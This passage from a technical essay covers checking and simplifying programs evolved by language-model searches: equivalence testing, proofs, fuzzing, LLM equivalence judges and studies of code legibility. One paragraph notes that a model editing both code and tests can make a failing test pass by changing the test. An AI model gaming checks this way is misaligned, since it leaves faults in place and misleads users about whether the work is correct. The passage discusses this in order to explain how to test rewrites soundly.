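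A test that always listed the tighter bin first would have run all 361,206 cases and found nothing. Changing the rewrite's last line restores the original's behaviour:

```python
return tightest if (cost, tightest) <= (limit, second) else second
```

Python compares the positions only if the costs are equal. The line is harder to explain, so a user may prefer the simpler version despite its two known exceptions.

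In 81 of the 4,764 cases in the second row, the two bins have equal room, so the different choice doesn't change the packing. Whether these cases count as differences depends on which outputs the user compares.

Testing pairs of bins is enough only because the algebra showed that other bins don't matter. This is not true of every heuristic. The best FunSearch heuristic for another set of packing problems, with item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, ends by subtracting from each bin's score the score of the bin before it:

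```python
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

NumPy uses the old scores for all these subtractions. If someone rewrote the line as a loop that goes through the bins in order, the loop would subtract scores it had already changed. Scores of 5, 3 and 4 become 5, −2 and 1 in the original, so the first bin wins, but they become 5, −2 and 6 in the loop, so the third bin wins. The versions agree when there are only two bins, so no test with only two bins would reveal the mistake.

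### Checking the output instead of the program

The cap set program needs even less testing, because only the eight-dimensional case matters. The user can run the simplified program once and check, for each pair of vectors in the output, that the third vector on their line is not in the set. If every pair passes, the output is a valid cap set, regardless of the program that produced it.

A separate check, comparing the output with the original set, shows whether the two programs agree. The comparison should ignore order, since the programs list the vectors in different orders. Agreement in eight dimensions does not imply agreement in nine. The evolved function takes the number of dimensions as an input, while the hand-written program refers to particular coordinates of an eight-dimensional vector.

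### Proofs and certificates

Even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test in full. Li and colleagues show two assembly programs that count the ones in a 64-bit number, one with a loop over the bits and one with a single processor instruction. At a billion inputs per second, testing all 2⁶⁴ would take about 585 years. A superoptimizer, a tool that searches for faster equivalent machine code, proved that the two programs give the same output for every input.

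For the bin packing rewrite, the proof is one line of algebra:

score of tightest bin − score of next tightest bin = `limit` − `cost`

This identity holds for all numbers, so it also covers fractional sizes and larger bins, as long as the computer does not round. It does not determine which bin wins when the difference is zero, so ties remain a problem.

Longer programs need longer proofs, which people usually write in a language such as Lean or Dafny that a computer can check. Language models struggled to write such proofs in 2025. In *VeriEquivBench* (2025), the best model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved none of a new collection of algorithmic problems, even with four attempts at each. It had solved 76% of an older collection. Newer models may well do better.

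A search can also require a proof from the start. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) searched for spacecraft controllers that came with certificates, which are formulas that imply a guarantee. Suppose a controller halves the distance *x* to a target at every step. Then *x*² falls to a quarter of its value each time, and this one calculation shows that the spacecraft gets ever closer from any starting point. On two of their three problems, Jain and colleagues checked the certificates in exact fractions during the search, and each check took milliseconds. They also gave the best run of each method a Lean proof.

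A certificate allows simplifications that strict equivalence forbids. If an evolved controller multiplied the distance by 0.5013, rounding the factor to 0.5 would change almost every output, but the distance would still shrink at every step. The user only has to check the certificate again.

In one docking experiment, every run that gave certified candidates a protected place found new certified designs, and no run without this rule did. A later search for certificates succeeded for only 2 of the 9,399 controllers from the runs without the rule. A user who wants a guarantee should therefore probably make it part of the search rather than add it during the clean-up.

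Jain and colleagues experimented only with the numbers in fixed formulas, not with program code, which is much harder to certify. A proof also applies only to the stated property of the stated model. When Jain and colleagues approximated the motion differently, the ranking of their best pursuit controllers changed.

### Sampling the inputs

If nobody can run every case or find a proof, the remaining option is differential testing, or running both programs on many generated inputs and comparing the results. If the results match on 2,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that the programs differ on less than about 0.15% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests) of inputs drawn in the same way.

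Testing on random cases works well for common differences. The rule that accepts gaps of up to 11 differs from the original in 1.3% of cases, so 2,000 random cases would almost certainly catch it, while 100 would miss it about a quarter of the time. Ties are much rarer. Only four of the 715,041 cases, counting both orders of the bins, reveal the problem, so 2,000 random cases have about a 1% chance of hitting one. Finding such cases requires testing inputs near the points where a program changes its decision.

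A fuzzer is a program that generates test inputs automatically. *DIFUZZI* (2026) is a public tool that uses one to compare two programs without existing tests.

### Differences that tests tend to miss

Rounding can make two correct-looking methods disagree. Kachroo and colleagues compare two programs that add up the first *n* decimals of a fraction. One does long division with whole numbers, and the other divides normally, converts the result to text and adds the digits. For 10/3 and *n* = 16, the first gives 48 and the second gives 50, because Python rounds 10/3 to 3.3333333333333335. For *n* up to 15, they agree on this fraction.

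Testers often tolerate small numerical errors. This is risky if a later step picks the highest score, as the bin packing skeleton does, because a difference in the last digit can change which bin is chosen.

Random numbers can make harmless changes look like errors. If a program draws a random number and never uses it, deleting that line shifts all later draws, so the output changes even with the same seed. The user then has to compare averages over many seeds, which can only show that the two versions perform about equally well.

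A simpler program may also be slower. If it replaces array operations with a loop, it may finish within the time limit on small test problems but not on large ones.

Finally, tests can't reveal faults on inputs they don't include. The `choose_bin` rewrite always reads two bins from the array, so it crashes if only one has room, a case the original handles. Omni's fault on small datasets, described earlier, was of this kind.

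### How often language models change behaviour

In an early study, *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro 180 refactoring tasks from 20 Java projects and had experts check the results. Of GPT-4's 176 solutions, 13 (7.4%) were unsafe, as were 9 of Gemini's 137 (6.6%). Eighteen of these 22 changed what the code did, and the other four did not compile.

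In one case, GPT-4 correctly made the requested change but also turned nested `if` statements into a single expression. This dropped a check for a missing value, so the new code could crash where the old code did not. To avoid such faults, Liu and colleagues detected which standard refactorings the model had made and redid them on the original code with IntelliJ IDEA, a well-tested programming tool. This reproduced most of the refactorings and avoided all 22 faults, but it only works for changes the tool supports.

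The measured error rate is higher when a computer searches for inputs on which the original and simplified programs give different outputs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 Python programs. They ran each new version and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted the new version as non-equivalent if any output differed. The table shows the results for simplification. HumanEval and MBPP contain short functions, and APPS contains whole programs.

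| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 13.2% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| Olmo-3 | 18.6% | 12.7% | 43.9% |
| CodeLlama | 33.3% | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| Codestral | 23.8% | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| StarChat2 | 26.2% | 33.3% | 45.5% |

About 26% of both the simplified and the optimised programs were not equivalent to the originals. These figures exclude 830 of the 4,368 new versions, which failed to compile or took too long, so the share of unusable results was higher. Models available in late 2026 are newer than the six tested and probably make fewer mistakes. The prompt also let a model return the program unchanged if it could not simplify it safely, so a model that attempted less could appear more reliable.

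The existing tests for these programs missed 202 of the 933 non-equivalent versions, or about 22%. If all the equivalent versions passed their tests, about 7% of the versions that passed were not equivalent.

Kachroo and colleagues provide related evidence from bug fixes by coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. They took 331 fixes written by an agent using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. All of the fixes had passed the project's tests. They then looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the official one, and confirmed a difference for 94 of them (28%). The true share may be higher, since they did not examine the fixes that their method had not flagged. Not all of these differences are errors, because a bug can have more than one acceptable fix. In a refactoring, however, any difference is an error because the original program defines the correct behaviour.

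### Can a model judge whether two programs are equivalent?

Asking a language model whether the original and simplified programs do the same thing is an unreliable check. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them labelled equivalent. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models often labelled heavily restructured programs as different when they were equivalent. On pairs of graphics-processor programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. A search that relied on such a model to check equivalence would reject many good simplifications.

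Some of the labels in this test were wrong. For the pairs based on programming contests, Li and colleagues treated two accepted answers to the same problem as equivalent. Kachroo and colleagues ran the programs and found inputs that contradicted 216 of the 1,200 Python labels. Their method can only refute a label of "equivalent". In two of the three Python categories, more than half of the 200 pairs with that label differed on some input, even though both programs in each pair had passed the contest's tests.

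In one of these categories, a judge that was always right would therefore have agreed with at most 72% of the labels. o3-mini agreed with 84%, so it must have agreed with some of the wrong labels. Another collection, BigCloneBench, has the same weakness. *CodeWalk* (2026) sampled pairs labelled equivalent in it and found that most gave different results when executed.

Newer models do far better on simple changes. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) pairs short Python programs with versions that have up to five small edits, such as renaming a variable, adding an unused line or swapping `and` with `or`. Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4.1-nano judged only 55.5% correctly because it labelled nearly every pair as different. Weaker models got worse as edits accumulated. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79% after one edit to 61% after five, which is a reason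 to check after every step of a clean-up and not only at the end.

A model can also judge a pair correctly without identifying what changed. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7% of the pairs correctly but could name the edit responsible for a difference only 54.4% of the time. These edits are much simpler than the algebra behind the bin packing rewrite.

Language models are more useful for suggesting test inputs than for judging whether two programs are equivalent. Kachroo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose inputs on which two programs might differ and to predict each program's output separately, so that its prediction for one could not influence the other. They then ran the programs. For the contest programs, execution confirmed 216 of the 230 disagreements between the method and the labels. A false alarm wastes only a short run, so it does less harm than a wrong verdict of "equivalent",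 which leaves the fault in place.

### Tests written by the model that did the rewriting

Many projects have too few tests, and a user may ask the model that simplified a program to write some. Those tests are weak evidence that the program still behaves the same, because a model that misses a case while rewriting will probably miss it again while testing. For instance, if GPT-4 removed a check for a missing value because it treated the value as always present, it would probably not write a test in which the value is missing.

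Suppose 10% of rewrites contain a fault. If independent tests catch 80% of the faults, about 2% of the rewrites that pass are still faulty. If the model's own tests catch only 40%, the figure rises to about 6%.

If the model works out a test's expected results from the simplified code, the test will pass even if the simplification introduced a fault. A model that can edit both the program and the tests can also make a failing test pass by changing the test.

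The frozen original supplies the correct output for any input, so the model only has to suggest inputs. If the model overlooks some cases, the tests can be less thorough, but this can't make a wrong answer look right. A fuzzer or a different model can add inputs that the first one missed, and the user can add boundary cases, such as two bins with exactly the same score, in both orders.

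## Is shorter code easier to understand?

Every length measure rests on the assumption that people understand short programs more easily than long ones. A simplified program can behave exactly like the original and still be no easier to understand. Studies of programmers only weakly support this assumption, and evolved code provides some clear counterexamples.

### How well code measures predict understanding

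*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 possible predictors of how well people understand code. Of these, 105 describe the code itself, including line counts, cyclomatic complexity and earlier readability scores, 11 describe the documentation, and 5 describe the reader's experience. Sixty-three developers, most of them students, each read up to eight of 50 Java methods. They said whether they understood each method and, if they said yes, answered three questions about it.

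None of the 121 measures correlated significantly with claimed or tested understanding across the 444 evaluations. Models that combined several measures did better, but not well enough for practical use.

Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of a four-line Java snippet that fetches a cookie and attaches it to a web request. The snippet is short and its names are clear, so readability measures rate it highly. But a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or cause an error. Line and token counts don't measure how much the reader must already know.

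The study provides limited evidence about simplification for two reasons. It included only 50 methods, so a modest link could go unnoticed. In a sample that size, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.28 between unrelated measures. The study also compared different methods, rather than longer and shorter versions of the same method. A 40-line sorting routine may be easier to follow than a 10-line piece of cryptography, yet each might become easier if someone shortened it.

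A stable link has also been hard to establish in other studies. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an experiment that had linked some static measures of code to understanding. It used the same code but tested bachelor's students instead of master's students, and its data did not support the original result.

Models seem to be better at predicting which of two pieces of code people will find easier to understand than at scoring one piece alone. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained models on data from Scalabrino and colleagues and on 12,100 readability ratings of 100 short Java snippets. Models that scored one snippet at a time beat simple guessing rules by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse. Models that compared two snippets beat their guessing rules by 137.8% on average, or by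 74.7% when predicting a particular developer's answer.

These percentages are relative. If a guessing rule scored 0.30 on some measure of accuracy, an improvement of 137.8% would raise the score to 0.71, which still leaves many errors. But the result suggests that the features of code carry some information about how hard it is to read. Comparing pairs of snippets also suits program search, where the user wants to know whether the simplified version is clearer than the original. The models were not tested on quite that comparison, because the snippets in each pair came from different methods.

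### Which formulas people can read

Formulas are easier to study than programs because their structure is simpler. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 334 people online, recruiting them through universities, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas.

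Half of the questions tested whether people could calculate a formula's output. One asked for the value of (5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) when *x*₁ is 8 and *x*₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other half tested whether people could describe how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined.

Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence to get a score out of 100. If 90% of answers were right and the average confidence was two thirds of the maximum, the score would be 60. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

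score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Non-arithmetic operations are functions such as sine, and a nesting is one such function directly inside another. Adding a variable or a constant with a plus sign creates two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Putting a sine directly inside a cosine lowers it by 8.6, nearly ten times as much.

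The table shows the model applied to formulas from the section on symbolic regression. The logarithm and the exponential, which the survey did not include, are treated like sine and cosine.

| Formula | Nodes | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + 3 | 3 | 78.0 |
| *A* × (0.06226 × log(*t* + 1.061) − 0.1400) | 10 | 71.2 |
| −0.1363 × *A* + 0.06226 × *A* × log(0.9425 × *t* + 1) | 14 | 69.4 |
| sin(cos(exp(*x*))) | 4 | 57.6 |

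The last formula has fewer nodes than the two above it but a much lower score. A formula with only addition and multiplication would need nearly 50 nodes to score as low, which is more than any formula in the survey had.

The model explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and its average error was 26%, so the 1.8-point gap between the two versions of the chemical law is negligible. The survey also did not cover what a formula means. A chemist might prefer the longer version, whatever its score, because one of its constants has a physical meaning.

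Virgolin and colleagues then ran two versions of a genetic programming search on 13 datasets, 50 times each. Both minimised prediction error, but one also minimised length and the other maximised the predicted score. The version that maximised the score usually found longer formulas with fewer functions. On the Tower dataset, its accurate formulas had a median of 9 nodes and a training error of 0.290, while those from the length-based version had 6 nodes and an error of 0.373. The longer formulas had the better predicted score, equal to that of a formula with only arithmetic.

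Virgolin and colleagues judged the resulting formulas to be at least as easy to interpret, but they based this on their own reading of examples and did not give the new formulas to a second group of respondents.

### A longer program that revealed more

FunSearch provides a similar case with program code. It is the second search that Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran to make their program for a 12-dimensional admissible set easier to interpret, with the number of high-priority vectors left out of the set as a tie-break. The original `priority` function has 12 lines and the new one has 23, but the code shows why the longer one was more revealing. Both functions go through the 12 positions of a vector and subtract points for certain combinations of entries. These are typical conditions from each:

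```python
# in both functions
if el[i] == 2 and el[i - 4] != 0:

# only in the longer function
if el[i] == 2 and el[i - 4] == 1 and el[i - 8] == 2:
```

In Python, a negative position counts from the end of the list, so when `i` is 0, `el[i - 4]` is the entry at position 8. Positions 0, 4 and 8 therefore form a closed group. A reader of the shorter function has to work this out by following the links from 0 to 8, from 8 to 4 and from 4 back to 0. In the longer function, five conditions each include all three positions on one line, which makes the symmetry within each group easier to see.

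The new score does not depend on code length, so a function could get a perfect score by storing all 792 vectors in the full set and returning 1 for those and 0 for everything else. A reader would learn nothing from it beyond the set itself. A longer search that used this score would probably need a length limit as well.

The evidence is also thin. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried the score on one program and did not run a comparison search that rewarded short code. The people who designed the score also judged the result.

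A short program does not guarantee an explanation either. In another experiment, researchers used FunSearch to find large sets of messages that a receiver cannot confuse with one another over a noisy channel. For a channel with nine symbols, a program a couple of lines long matched the best known results for every message length from 3 to 7. The researchers called the program surprisingly simple and suggested that mathematicians could analyse it further, so even this short program left open why it works.

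### Readable heuristics that experts could not explain

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined heuristics from FunSearch and EoH. They count a heuristic as interpretable if a reader could have predicted from its code that it would beat best fit. Being able to follow the code's steps is not enough.

The easiest heuristic to interpret was one of the longest. This is the ten-threshold program for the standard data, mentioned earlier, which they call c12. It has 25 lines and gives these scores:

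| Gap left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and leaves a gap of at least 50, so it scores 0.99. The heuristic therefore never chooses a bin with a gap of 8 to 21. Five of the eleven branches only give different scores to bins in this range, and Herrmann and Pallez note that a user can delete them. The remaining rule is simply to fill a bin if the gap would be 7 or less, and otherwise take the first bin that would keep at least 22 units free.

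A reader can't tell from the code alone why this works. Gaps under 20 can never be filled in these data, so avoiding medium-sized gaps helps when many more items are coming. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than best fit on average, because too few later items arrived to fill the space it had saved. To predict this, a reader has to know how the items are distributed and think about what happens over a long run.

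The FunSearch heuristic for items from a Weibull distribution, c14, is much shorter but much harder to understand. It computes one formula for each bin and changes the sign of the result unless the item fits exactly. It ends with the subtraction of neighbouring scores described in the previous section. With item size *s*, space *b* in the bin and capacity *c*, the formula is

(*b* − *c*)² / *s* + *b*² / *s*² + *b*² / *s*³

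Suppose an item of 50 arrives and the bins, which hold 100 units, have 60, 80 and 100 units left. The table shows the scores for two different orders of the same bins:

| Space left, in order | Scores before the subtraction | Final scores | Chosen bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5, −10.6, −4.1 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | the one with 80 |
| 80, 60, 100 | −10.6, −33.5, −4.1 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | the empty one |

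Swapping two bins changes the decision, although their order doesn't affect how well the item fits. A reader can work out a single choice with a calculator, but it is hard to see from the code what the heuristic does over thousands of items.

Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to work out what c14 does. They used it to pack 50,000 items and compared each of its choices with that of worst fit, which puts an item into the used bin with the most space. The choices were mostly the same, except that c14 opened a new bin whenever worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. This threshold appears nowhere in the code. They conclude that they had to study c14 as if it were a black box, a program whose code they could not read. Even their final description of c14 matches its behaviour only roughly.

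They make the same point with a formula from an earlier study of job scheduling, which ranks jobs by log₁₀(*r*) × *n* + 870 × log₁₀(*s*), where *r* is the release time, *n* the number of machines and *s* the size. The model by Virgolin and colleagues would score this formula 68, not far below the maximum. People can probably calculate with it, but it is not obvious why it would order jobs well.

### A simpler heuristic, found by hand

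From their analysis, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a family of heuristics with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. A compact version looks like this:

```python
def heuristic(item, bins, a=5, b=24):
  gap = bins - item
  return np.where(gap <= a, 1000 - gap, np.where(gap < b, -1, 1))
```

If the item would leave a gap of at most *a* in any bin, it goes into the bin with the smallest gap. Otherwise it goes into the first bin that would keep at least *b* units free. Other versions use best fit or worst fit to choose among the bins that would keep that much space.

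| Item sizes | Thresholds | Improvement over best fit | Improvement over the evolved heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100, evenly spread | *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% over c12 |
| Weibull distribution | *a* = 1, *b* = 21, with worst fit | 3.39% | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH's heuristic |

Finding good thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez chose them separately for each distribution, and if they tuned and measured on the same test problems, part of the 0.12% advantage may come from the tuning. Even if the two kinds of heuristic performed equally well, the simple one would be preferable because a reader can see what each threshold does and adjust it. The evolved heuristics did not transfer well to other distributions. Fixed thresholds would have the same problem, but retuning two numbers is much easier than running a new search.

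Herrmann and Pallez think the bin packing results are too weak to support a claim of mathematical discovery. They found that 744 papers had cited FunSearch by October 2025 and 91 of those mentioned bin packing, but they found none that built on the ideas in the heuristics. This could mean the heuristics are hard to interpret, or that few people care about these particular item sizes.

On the other hand, the two-threshold rule closely resembles c12, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several heuristics used the tightest bin only when the fit was very tight. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their work follows the process FunSearch's developers had in mind, in which a search produces a program and researchers then study it. They also concede that knowing something better than best fit existed probably helped. The evolved code may therefore have contributed an idea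 in the case of c12, but little more than proof that improvement was possible in the case of c14.

### Explaining programs in plain language

Instead of shortening a program, a user can ask a language model to explain it. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) does this for job-shop scheduling, where a rule decides which job each machine in a factory should process next. It evolves the rules with genetic programming, which often produces large trees, and then uses a language model to turn the finished rules into readable reports. The model also writes starting rules for new runs, based on good rules from earlier runs. It takes no part in the search, so it doesn't have to be called for every candidate.

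The explanation doesn't change the rule, so the schedules get no worse, and the rule can be as long as the problem requires. But the explanation may be wrong. Better schedules show that a rule works, but not that a planner who has read the report could predict the rule's choices.

A description of code can mislead. EoH has the language model develop a plain-language idea together with the code. In its bin packing heuristic for Weibull items, a comment describes one line as an adjustment "to penalize large bins". The line adds 0.8 points to a bin's score when the item would leave a gap of more than three times its own size, and 0.3 points otherwise. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, so this line favours large bins, contrary to the comment.

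A user can check an explanation by turning it into a program and measuring how often it disagrees with the original on the same inputs. For example, Herrmann and Pallez's description of c14 is precise enough to code. The heuristic uses a bin that fits exactly if there is one, otherwise uses worst fit if the gap would exceed 20, and otherwise opens a new bin. An explanation such as "balances tight fits against future flexibility" is too vague to check this way, and it doesn't help a reader predict what the program will do.

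### Following the search as it runs

Seeing how a program developed can also help people understand it. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays a running search as a tree of programs. Users can compare programs, read summaries of their strategies and ask a language model to explain the code line by line. They can also suggest a change, merge two programs or exclude one from further development.

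They began by interviewing eight engineers and researchers who had tried ShinkaEvolve's web interface. Participants could see plenty of scores and code, but not which ideas the programs used. Two found the short descriptions of each change most helpful, although the interface made these easy to miss. An experienced user, also a co-author, used to paste programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

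Twelve people then tried both interfaces, in varying order, on two optimisation tasks. They had 25 minutes with each. For the first 15 they looked for promising programs, described their strategies and looked for weaknesses in the evaluation. In the remaining 10 they guided the search, or wrote down how they would have guided it when the interface did not allow it. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires with seven-point scales:

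| Measure | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the search (average) | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| Usability (average) | 6.31 | 4.61 |
| Overall workload (median, lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |

EvoMaestro did significantly better on all eight questions about understanding and usability. The language model's explanations received an average rating of 6.42, the highest of any item. Participants did not report significantly less effort or greater success at the tasks.

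These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the search. Liang and colleagues asked participants to describe the programs' strategies, but they report ratings and comments, not a count of correct descriptions. They warn that the model's explanations can be plausible but wrong, so people might feel well informed and be mistaken. Three of the twelve participants had also taken part in the earlier interviews. Because EvoMaestro differs from the other interface in many ways, the study cannot show how much the explanations alone contributed.

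A longer trial suggests that some useful insights do not require reading code. The co-author used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over a week to improve a program that routes traffic in a computing cluster, and wrote no code himself. He noticed in the test results that the best programs ran for at most 20 seconds, although the limit was 50. He told the model to make the program keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging that version's parent with a different program then raised the score to 45,000.

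### How to test legibility

A proper test would measure what people can do after reading a program. The questions could look like this for c12:

| Ability | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a choice | An item of 50 arrives. The bins have 60 and 75 units left, in that order, and the rest are empty. Where does it go? | Into the bin with 75 |
| Know the limits | Will the heuristic beat best fit on 50 items? | Probably not |
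| Adapt the program | The smallest item is now 30. What should change? | Raise the upper threshold from 21 to about 30 |

The first question is useful because best fit would choose the bin with 60. If the test included only cases where the two heuristics agree, a reader who assumed best fit would answer every question correctly without understanding the program.

The test should also ask readers whether they think they understand the program, and compare their replies with how well they answer the questions about it. De Silva and colleagues use such a measure, counting the cases where someone claims to understand code but gets at least half of the questions wrong. A simplification that raised confidence without raising the number of correct answers would do harm. Reading time is a less reliable measure. In the data from Scalabrino and colleagues, it ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds, and much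 of this variation probably comes from differences between readers rather than in the code.

To isolate the effect of length, a study should give different readers different versions of the same program, such as the evolved original, a shortened version and the original with an explanation. All versions have to behave identically so that the same questions have the same answers. No reader should see two versions of one program, because the first would help them understand the second. Each reader could still see several programs, each in a different version, to even out differences in skill.

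One group should be able to run the program without seeing its code. If this group did as well as the others, reading the code would have added nothing to what people learn from running the program, which is what Herrmann and Pallez found with c14. Another group could learn only that some rule beats best fit, to see how many find the two thresholds on their own.

Such a test needs more readers than most of these studies had. Suppose shortening a program raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 70%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 350 answers per version, or about 45 readers per version answering eight questions each. Answers from the same reader tend to be similar, so the experiment would actually need more readers.

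## Does simpler code score worse?

Evidence on whether simpler programs score worse is mixed. Van Stein and colleagues found that complex programs scored higher on two tasks and lower on a third. Using a program skeleton probably raised FunSearch's scores, and Zhang and colleagues' length controls shortened programs by half or more with almost no change in score. Simplicity can also affect how a program performs on unfamiliar inputs, how long the search takes and how many tokens it uses.

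### What a simpler model of behaviour gives up

The clearest measurements come from programs that model how people and animals learn from rewards. A subject repeatedly chooses among a few options and sometimes receives a reward. The program reads the latest choice and reward, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues adapted FunSearch to write programs that model the behavior of three species, and the programs outperformed the best existing models for each (*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, 2025). According to a thread announcing the work (*Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?*, 2025), the programs formed a kind of "efficient frontier" between interpretability and accuracy, and the researchers chose their final programs mostly on accuracy.

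A follow-up measured the price of simplicity on such a frontier. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, ran a two-stage search on five datasets. In the first stage, AlphaEvolve maximised fit and ignored complexity. The measure of fit is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program gave to the choices the subject actually made. If it gave two choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its fit would be √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The search used half of the subjects, and the table shows the average results for the other half, in percentage points:

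| Subjects and task | Gain over the handcrafted model | Difference from a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | not significant |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | +0.17 |

The programs predicted about as well as neural networks, but they were hard to read. Their Halstead effort averaged 12.7 times that of the handcrafted models. One program keeps 20 variables in memory and has several overlapping mechanisms.

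The second stage started from the Pareto front of the first and rewarded only simplicity, but it rejected every program whose fit fell below a floor. Kasenberg and colleagues tried three floors, which required a program to keep 50%, 75% or 90% of the best program's gain over the handcrafted model, so their study also tests different strengths of parsimony pressure. For example, if the handcrafted model scored 0.50 and the best program 0.56, the floors would be 0.53, 0.545 and 0.554.

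| Version | Share of the gain it must keep | Halstead effort relative to the fit-only program | The researchers' impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit only | | 100% | too long and complex to interpret readily |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 9.8% | readily understandable |

Giving up at most a tenth of the gain removes 70% of the effort. Lowering the floor from medium to low can lose another quarter of the gain and removes only about four more percentage points of effort, but the researchers found only the low-floor programs easy to understand.

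The second stage doesn't reward fit above the floor, so its programs probably end up close to it. In all five datasets, fit on held-out subjects fell significantly as the floor was lowered, so the simplified programs scored worse than the most complicated ones from the same search. But the low-floor programs averaged only 59% of the effort of the models experts had written by hand, and at least 39 of the 43 simplified programs still fitted significantly better than those models.

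A researcher looking for the main idea can ignore this loss, but one who wants every detail of the mechanism can't. In three of the datasets, the whole gain is about half a percentage point, so a low-floor program would lose about a quarter of a point. If the fit fell from 0.6025 to 0.6, single predictions would barely change, but over 1,000 choices the data would be about 64 times as likely under the better program.

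### Tuning constants instead of adding code

In other searches, the last gains in score may come from better constants rather than from changes to the surrounding code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* examined 121 runs of 100 steps each, using five language models. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten C++ problems from ALE-bench, a benchmark built from programming contests.

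On the mathematical tasks, the median run ended with 1.33 times as many lines as it started with and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The ALE programs started large and stayed about the same size.

The researchers had a language model label every edit with one or more of nine types. Its labels matched a person's exactly for 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits. Tuning constants was the most common type, but other types were more likely to help:

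- Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score.
- Edits that added or removed an outside library had 3.58 times the odds, though there were only 104 of them.

Some code growth was useful. Edits that added a new component beside the existing code were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of the final programs as among all edits. Removing code can help too. On a task that asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, one edit deleted the program's entire final phase and raised the score by 0.067. The same edit changed several constants, so the deletion may not account for the whole gain.

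The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines had appeared in an ancestor of the program and then been deleted. In one run, the model changed `cooling_rate` from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the original line a few steps later, then deleted and restored it once more. The typical gap between deletion and return was five steps.

The main text calls the repeated lines behind the 30% figure byte-identical, but the appendix also counts lines that differ only in their numbers and changes that affect only comments or spacing. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, partly because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing. Restoring old lines wastes steps but doesn't necessarily make programs longer. Cleaning up code in the middle of a search may not keep it short, because the model may write the same clutter again.

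The strongest result comes from tuning constants in 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. A language model chose up to eight constants in each program and a range for each constant. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier trials to choose the next one, then tried 24 combinations of values for each program. The best combination improved 22 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse.

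The researchers compared the tuned versions of 15 programs with the best program from the end of the same run. The tuned program matched or beat the final program in 13 cases, with a median difference of 0.025. In the most extreme case, an intermediate program scored 0.886 after tuning, while the run finished with a score of 0.521.

This suggests that a user could often stop a search early and tune the constants of the simpler program. Suppose a program grows from 100 lines to 133 over a run, as the median ratio implies, and has 115 lines halfway through. If tuning lifts the halfway program to the final score, better constants could have replaced whatever the last 18 lines added to the score.

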